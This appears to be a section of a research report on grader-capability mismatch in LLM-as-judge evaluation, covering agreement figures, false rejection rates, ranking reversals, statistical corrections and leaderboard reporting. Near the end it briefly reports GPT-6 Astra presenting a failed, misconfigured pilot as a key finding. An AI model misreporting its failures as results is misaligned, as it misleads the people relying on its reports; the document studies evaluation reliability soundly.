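Across both models in the two-model example, the grader agrees with the experts on 90.5% of answers. That figure alone would make the grader seem reliable, although it rejects correct answers from the stronger model twice as often as correct answers from the weaker one. A grader can agree with experts on most answers and still be biased in either direction. The strict judge in the Korean fire-safety study agreed with Chae and colleagues on 88.3% of answers, and nearly all of its errors were false rejections. The *VisualNeedle* grader agreed with its reviewers on 96.4%, and nearly all of its errors were false acceptances.

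In *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested how well agreement figures describe judges. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two replies. On MT-Bench, the judges matched human choices 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51.

Correcting for chance agreement can't explain that whole difference. If three verdicts (the first reply, the second or a tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them, so handling ties badly would lower only a judge's kappa. The same judge can therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on whether the evaluator counts ties.

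Agreement on one benchmark was also a poor guide to agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels reflect human preferences. On JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively better, it ranked twentieth and matched the labels only 66% of the time. If a judge's accuracy can change this much between sets of answers, its accuracy on older models' answers may not hold for a newer, stronger model's answers.

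Some developers report how often a judge repeats its own verdicts, which is even less informative because a judge that rejects every qualified answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, among the highest in the study, but it chose the reply in one position about 69% of the time even though each pair appeared in both orders.

Norman and colleagues found that reply length had almost no effect on any judge's choice. This makes length a less likely cause of false rejections, but the result comes from a single prompt that asked judges to compare replies, and judges using a strict pass-or-fail rubric could behave differently. The researchers also switched off the built-in reasoning of several judges. They didn't compare error rates by the strength of the model being judged, so the study provides no direct evidence on mismatch.

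High agreement is especially easy to achieve on a strong model's answers. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of how often they accept correct answers and how often they reject wrong ones. A judge can't raise this average by passing everything. In the two-model example, the judge averages 94% on the weaker model's answers and about 86% on the stronger model's. A low average could come from rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones, so evaluators should publish both error rates for each model.

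### When experts disagree

Experts don't always agree on what is correct. When a second person re-marked students' mathematics answers for Mao and colleagues, the two marks were identical 82% of the time. To measure how consistently project maintainers reviewed code, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. They were strict partly about coding style, but an audit that treated every human rejection as final would have counted nearly a third of these changes as failures.

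The human grader can also be wrong. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that passed a proof only if all three judges passed it. The rule disagreed with a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs, and in 76 of those cases it failed a proof that the human had passed. GPT-5.5 re-marked 15 of the 76 without seeing either verdict and agreed with the rule on eight. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, so this doesn't prove the human wrong, but counting all 76 as false rejections would probably overstate the problem.

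If the experts can't agree after discussion, the evaluator can calculate the false rejection rate twice, counting the disputed answers first as correct and then as wrong. Suppose the experts had failed to agree on ten of the stronger model's 40 rejected answers that were counted as correct. Counting those ten as wrong would lower its false rejection rate from 12% to about 9%. The stronger model would still have the higher rate, but the difference would be smaller and harder to distinguish from chance.

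### When experts know less than the model

An expert who can't follow an answer may accept a convincing mistake. Because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, this could make it look as if there is a mismatch when there isn't. Suppose only 50 of the stronger model's 250 rejected answers are correct, and the experts wrongly accept a quarter of the wrong answers they review. They would then mark about 40 out of every 100 rejected answers correct, as in the two-model example, but half of those 40 would be wrong. The stronger model's true false rejection rate would be about 7%, close to the weaker model's 6%.

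Experts can also make the opposite error and miss a false rejection. If an expert doesn't know that drug X is unsafe in kidney failure, they may agree with a grader that rejects an answer for including that exception. Reviewing more answers doesn't correct either error. Choi and colleagues show that an evaluator can adjust for experts' mistakes if their error rates are known, for instance from testing them on answers that a more qualified panel has already judged. Those answers should include some from a strong model, since experts may make more mistakes on them.

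*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to grade answers that no available expert can fully check. A critic model has to point to a specific error, such as a false step in a proof, and if a panel of other models can't agree on whether the error is real, a person decides. Checking one step usually takes less knowledge than checking a whole proof. In a test with eight models on mathematics, the rankings stayed consistent when weaker models took over the human role.

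An auditor could require the grader to name the error behind each rejection, then have an expert check whether the error is there. If the expert confirms a serious error, the rejection was right. If the alleged error isn't there, the answer may still be wrong for another reason, so the number of such cases is an upper limit on the number of false rejections.

Marro and colleagues also let a critic win by showing that an answer omits steps needed to verify it. An auditor should count those cases separately, because a strong model may skip a step that is correct but not obvious to the person checking it.

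## What grading errors do to rankings, and how far they can be corrected

Once an audit has measured the grader's error rates for each model, an evaluator can work out whether the errors were large enough to put the models in the wrong order. If the grader's rates of rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the models stay in the right order, apart from chance. With a grader-capability mismatch, that is no longer guaranteed.

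### When the better model falls behind

Suppose a grader accepts 5% of every model's wrong answers. Model A answers 80% of the questions correctly, and the grader rejects 5% of its correct answers. Model B answers 88% correctly, but the grader rejects 15% of its correct answers. Their recorded scores are:

A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77.0%

B: 0.88 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 75.4%

B is eight points better than A but ranks below it. The order flips once B's false rejection rate passes about 13.2%. When both models have the same false acceptance rate, the tipping point is:

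B's tipping point = 1 − false acceptance rate − (A's true score ÷ B's true score) × (1 − A's false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

If A stays as it is and B's true score varies, the formula gives these results:

| B's true score | B's true lead | False rejection rate above which B ranks below A |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1 point | 6.1% |
| 82% | 2 points | 7.2% |
| 84% | 4 points | 9.3% |
| 88% | 8 points | 13.2% |
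| 95% | 15 points | 19.2% |

When two models are a point or two apart, a difference in their false rejection rates too small for most audits to detect can reverse their ranking. Large leads are much safer. In the audit example with false rejection rates of 12% and 6%, the stronger model still led by 25 points. Opus 4.5's false rejection rate of 17% to 19% on CORE-Bench could hide an eight-point lead over a rival with a rate of only 5%, though nobody has measured a rival's rate.

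False acceptances can partly hide a mismatch. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of a strong model's mistakes. If the grader accepted 18% of B's wrong answers instead of 5%, B would draw level with A. But a strong model has few wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate must rise a lot to offset a modest rise in false rejections.

In the *VisualNeedle* audit, human review reversed the order of two Gemini 3.1 Pro runs on the same 300 questions. The grader put the main run seven answers ahead of the extra run, but the human reviewers put it two behind. A gap of two could easily be chance, so it is fair to conclude that the runs were about equal and that grading errors created the main run's lead.

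### What an agreement figure guarantees

Few leaderboards have error rates for each model, but many developers know how often their judge agrees with experts. If the judge grades a share r of a model's answers correctly, it misgrades the remaining 1 − r. At worst, all of those mistakes go in the same direction, and the model's score is off by 1 − r. One model's score could be too low by that amount and another's too high, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that an agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only when the true gap between the two models is larger than 2(1 − r).

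If a judge grades 95% of each model's answers correctly, its errors can shift each score by up to five points, so the ranking of two models is guaranteed only when their true scores differ by more than ten points. For example, if model A's true score is 80% and model B's is 88%, the judge could give A 85% and B 83%. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the order of two models that are two points apart, the judge would need to grade more than 99% of each model's answers correctly.

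That is a worst case, and real errors usually partly cancel. In the *VisualNeedle* audit, the lowest agreement for any run was 95.3%, so the gap between two runs could have been wrong by up to 9.3 points. The recorded scores were between 0 and 4.7 points too high, so no gap was wrong by more than 4.7 points. An error that raises every score by about the same amount has little effect on a ranking.

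Dorner and colleagues' test with Llama 3 70B, described earlier, showed that a fairly accurate judge can scramble a ranking. In another test, they simulated better models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers on MMLU, so the true order was known. They then graded all of these models against GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right. The resulting ranking was also badly out of order. At 84% accuracy, the bound guarantees the correct order only for gaps above 32 points, and the gaps between these models were far smaller.

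Both judges are now old, and in these tests they only supplied an answer key. A current judge that has the official answer should do much better, but at 95% agreement the ten-point guarantee is the same for a new judge as for an old one.

### Subtracting the judge's error

An evaluator who knows a judge's average error on a model's answers can remove it from the score. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many cheap measurements with a few reliable ones, does this in four steps:

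1. The judge marks a large set of the model's answers.
2. Experts mark a small random sample of further answers from the same model, and the judge marks those too.
3. For each answer in the sample, the evaluator subtracts the judge's mark from the experts' mark, then averages the differences.
4. The evaluator adds that average to the judge's score on the large set.

With N answers marked only by the judge and n marked by both, and each mark either 1 or 0, the estimator is:

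corrected score = (sum of the judge's marks on the N answers) ÷ N + (sum of expert mark − judge mark on the n answers) ÷ n

The estimate is unbiased because the judge's average error appears in both terms with opposite signs. The table shows the estimate for models A and B, with 10,000 answers marked by the judge alone and 500 marked by both. The counts match the true error rates exactly, which a real sample would do only approximately.

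| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on 10,000 answers | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 500 reviewed | 20 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 500 reviewed | 5 | 3 |
| Correction | +3.0 points | +12.6 points |
| Corrected score | 80.0% | 88.0% |

The correction restores the true order, but this simple form of it uses the experts' time poorly. B's corrected score has a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points. Averaging the 500 expert marks and ignoring the judge would have given a margin of about 2.8 points. The judge's average error is harder to estimate than B's score because the judge misgrades 13.8% of B's answers, while only 12% of B's answers are wrong.

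Dorner and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to take a weighted average of the two estimates. The corrected score gets a weight λ and the plain average of the expert marks gets 1 − λ. The weight that gives the smallest error is:

λ = covariance of expert and judge marks ÷ [(1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's marks]

λ is larger when the judge's marks follow the experts' more closely, and is about 0.77 for model A and 0.43 for model B. The margins of error fall to 1.9 points for A and 2.3 points for B, and B leads by 8 points, plus or minus 3. The experts would have to mark more than 1,000 answers from each model to reduce the margin on B's lead to 2 points, and even that would be barely enough to separate models two points apart.

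The evaluator has to estimate the correction separately for each model. Suppose experts audit only model A, find error rates of 5% and 5%, and the evaluator assumes the same rates for B. Reversing the formula for recorded scores gives:

estimated true score = (recorded score − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

B's estimate is (0.754 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, or 78.2%, and A's is 80%, so B still ranks second. Correcting every model's score with the same error rates widens the gaps between models again, but it can't account for error rates that differ from one model to another.

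Even correcting each model's score separately fixes only the average. It doesn't identify which of the other 10,000 verdicts were wrong, and if the experts who graded the sample accepted convincing mistakes, the corrected score includes their errors too.

### Why the saving stops at half

Adding a judge is meant to reduce the number of expert marks needed. For model A, 500 expert marks and 10,000 judge marks together are about as precise as 1,650 expert marks alone. The judge helps less with model B, which it misgrades more often, and the same combination is only about as precise as 770 expert marks.

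Dorner and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. If the judge agrees with the truth on at least half of a model's answers, but no more often than the model itself is right, then no unbiased method can do better than doubling the number of expert marks, however many judge marks it uses. The limit applies to B, because the judge agrees with the truth on 86.2% of B's answers and B is right on 88%. It doesn't apply to A, which is right on only 80% of its answers, while the judge agrees with the truth on 95% of them.

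The proof has two parts. In the first, the possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the experts' marks:

largest possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

In the second, ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model. To see why, suppose a model gets 88 of 100 answers right and the judge misgrades 12 of the 100. The judge's marks are most informative if all 12 mistakes are false rejections. Every answer it passes is then correct, so experts have nothing to add there. It fails 24 answers, 12 wrong and 12 correct, so a failed answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

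Before the judge's verdict is known, the variance of a single answer's mark is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106. Afterwards, only the 24% of answers that failed are still uncertain. Each has a variance of 0.25, which averages 0.06 over all answers. About 57% of the variance remains, so the evaluator needs at least 57% as many expert marks as without the judge. This figure approaches 50% for a model close to perfect. It is higher if the judge makes more errors or if some of its errors are false acceptances.

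High agreement between a judge and the truth doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of expert marks needed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes nine out of ten of its answers at random. The recorded score is 90%, so the judge has no bias, and it agrees with the truth on 82% of answers. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, and the evaluator would need as many expert marks to establish that the bias is zero as to measure the score directly.

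In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the largest possible gain was almost always below two, and often well below on MMLU. The exception was when the leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

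The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the largest gain from prediction-powered inference is 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter as many mistakes could make each expert mark worth up to eight marks. That accuracy is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as is often the case when the judge has a correct reference answer. Sampling different kinds of answers separately can also make expert marks more useful, although Dorner and colleagues found that a version of the correction designed for such samples still rarely more than doubled the value of expert marks on strong models. The limit matters most for open-ended work without a reliable reference, where a judge is also most likely to know less than the model.

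### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

A newer method, constrained maximum likelihood, allows a little bias to get a more stable estimate, so the proof about unbiased methods doesn't apply to it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate the true score and the judge's two error rates together. The method picks the values that make the observed marks most probable, while keeping the error rates within a plausible range.

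Each mark adds some information. The probability that the experts find an answer correct and the judge rejects it is the true score times the false rejection rate. When only the judge has marked an answer, the formula for recorded scores gives the probability of a pass.

The expert-marked answers determine the range allowed for each error rate. Suppose experts mark 100 of model B's answers and find 88 correct, but the judge rejected 13 of those 88. The method's default 75% credible interval then restricts the false rejection rate to between roughly 11% and 20%. With 1,000 expert-marked answers and the same proportions, the range narrows to about 14% to 16%. The constraint matters most when experts have marked few answers, because an unconstrained estimate can then take implausible values.

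Shen and colleagues tested the method on a small model that classified toxic comments and on the safety of replies from Alpaca-7B. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% when expert marks were scarce. Those reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more expert marks. In both tests the judge was much larger than the model it marked, so the results provide little evidence about judges weaker than the model.

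This method still works when the judge's error rates differ between models, provided the evaluator estimates each model's rates from expert marks on that model's answers. It assumes that the expert-marked and judge-marked answers are random samples from the same model.

Fixing the error rates in advance or borrowing them from an older model is risky. Shen and colleagues prove that if the assumed rates are wrong, the resulting bias remains however many answers the evaluator collects. For model B, assuming A's 5% false rejection rate would pull the estimate from 88% toward 78%. By their formula, when a model is right 88% of the time, a small error in the assumed false rejection rate biases the estimate about seven times as much as an equal error in the false acceptance rate, because there are about seven times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

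Even so, evaluators have a strong reason to borrow error rates measured on another model. If the judge's error rates on B's answers were known exactly, the same 500 expert marks and 10,000 judge marks would be as precise as about 4,100 expert marks, compared with about 770 when the rates have to be estimated. Having to estimate B's error rates therefore loses most of the potential saving in expert marks. One large audit could supply the error rates for every later model if the judge erred at the same rates on all of them, but when the rates differ, each new model needs its own audit, especially the strongest.

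Shen and colleagues suggest that future work could transfer error rates from a task with many human labels to one with few. Such a transfer would first need a check for mismatch. Their theory also covers only fixed error rates. The practical version takes its ranges from the same expert marks it then uses to estimate the score. This worked well in their tests, but they have no proof that it always will.

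### What a leaderboard should publish

Nobody can correct a leaderboard's scores without details of the grading. The leaderboard should therefore identify the exact version of the grader, which for a judge means the model, the full prompt, the threshold for passing an answer and the number of runs. "Graded by a language model" isn't an adequate description, because a few words of instruction can move marks by several points, as they did in the experiments with "strict" and "rigorous" prompts.

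It should also publish both error rates for each model, along with the number of answers the experts reviewed. For models A and B, the entries might look like this, with 95% intervals:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded score | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| False rejection rate | 5% (3–8%) | 15% (12–19%) |
| False acceptance rate | 5% (2–11%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Corrected score | 80.0% (±1.9) | 88.0% (±2.3) |

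The table shows that B's low recorded score comes from false rejections. The false acceptance rates are much less certain, because the experts saw only 100 wrong answers from A and 60 from B, but these rates also affect the scores less. Auditing every entry on a long leaderboard would be expensive, so a reasonable compromise is to audit the leading models and a few weaker ones, and mark the other scores as uncorrected.

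When developers repair a grader, they should re-mark the saved answers of every model. If they re-mark only the newest model's answers, the older models don't benefit from the repair. For this reason, Opus 4.5's re-marked 95% on CORE-Bench isn't comparable with the other scores on that leaderboard. Re-marking old answers is easy if the developers have kept them, but often impossible if they haven't.

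Models should share a rank when the difference between them is smaller than the grading error. With the audits above, a lead of two points would have an interval from about −1 to +5, which would not justify ranking one model above the other. If nobody has audited the models separately, 2(1 − r) can serve as a cautious threshold, where r is the lowest agreement rate for any model. At 95% agreement, models within ten points of each other would tie, leaving many leaderboards without a clear leader. Developers can audit the top models to replace this worst-case threshold with one based on measured error.

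Some benchmarks lack basic documentation. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI completed reviews of eight benchmarks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It rated one as verified and three as flawed, and the other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict. The sample is small, and the reviews may cover much more than grading.

### Two models that tie on an index

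Another Epoch AI project, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. But when people graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. This difference could be mistaken for evidence of a mismatch.

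If the benchmarks' automated graders rejected more of Fable 5.2's correct answers, hand grading could reveal a lead that the index had hidden. But Epoch's tasks also differed from those in the index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round that included graphic design and planning research projects, and required models to gather context and use tools. It also notes that benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade. Fable 5.2 may be better at Epoch's kind of work without being better at what the index measures.

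A near-tie on the index can also hide real differences in particular subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 and 164 for the previous versions of the two models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Other tasks can produce a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

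The October round also fits poorly with the theory that automated grading holds the Claude models back. Epoch's staff graded that work to the same standard, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%, about as close as they were on the index. The round had only 11 tasks, so one task could move a model's average by up to nine points. Both rounds are too small to show much about graders.

Hand grading could also separate two models by removing undeserved credit from one of them. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget (a limit on how much text a model can produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The human graders recognised the mistake, but a judge looking for a clearly stated finding might have accepted it.

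Epoch could test whether the grader or the tasks explain the 17 points by having a judge mark the same work with the same rubric. If the judge also put Fable 5.2 about 17 points ahead, the tasks would be the likely explanation. If it scored the two models about equally, the grading would explain the difference, and comparing the judge's verdicts with the human ones would show whether the judge had rejected Fable 5.2's good work or accepted GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes.
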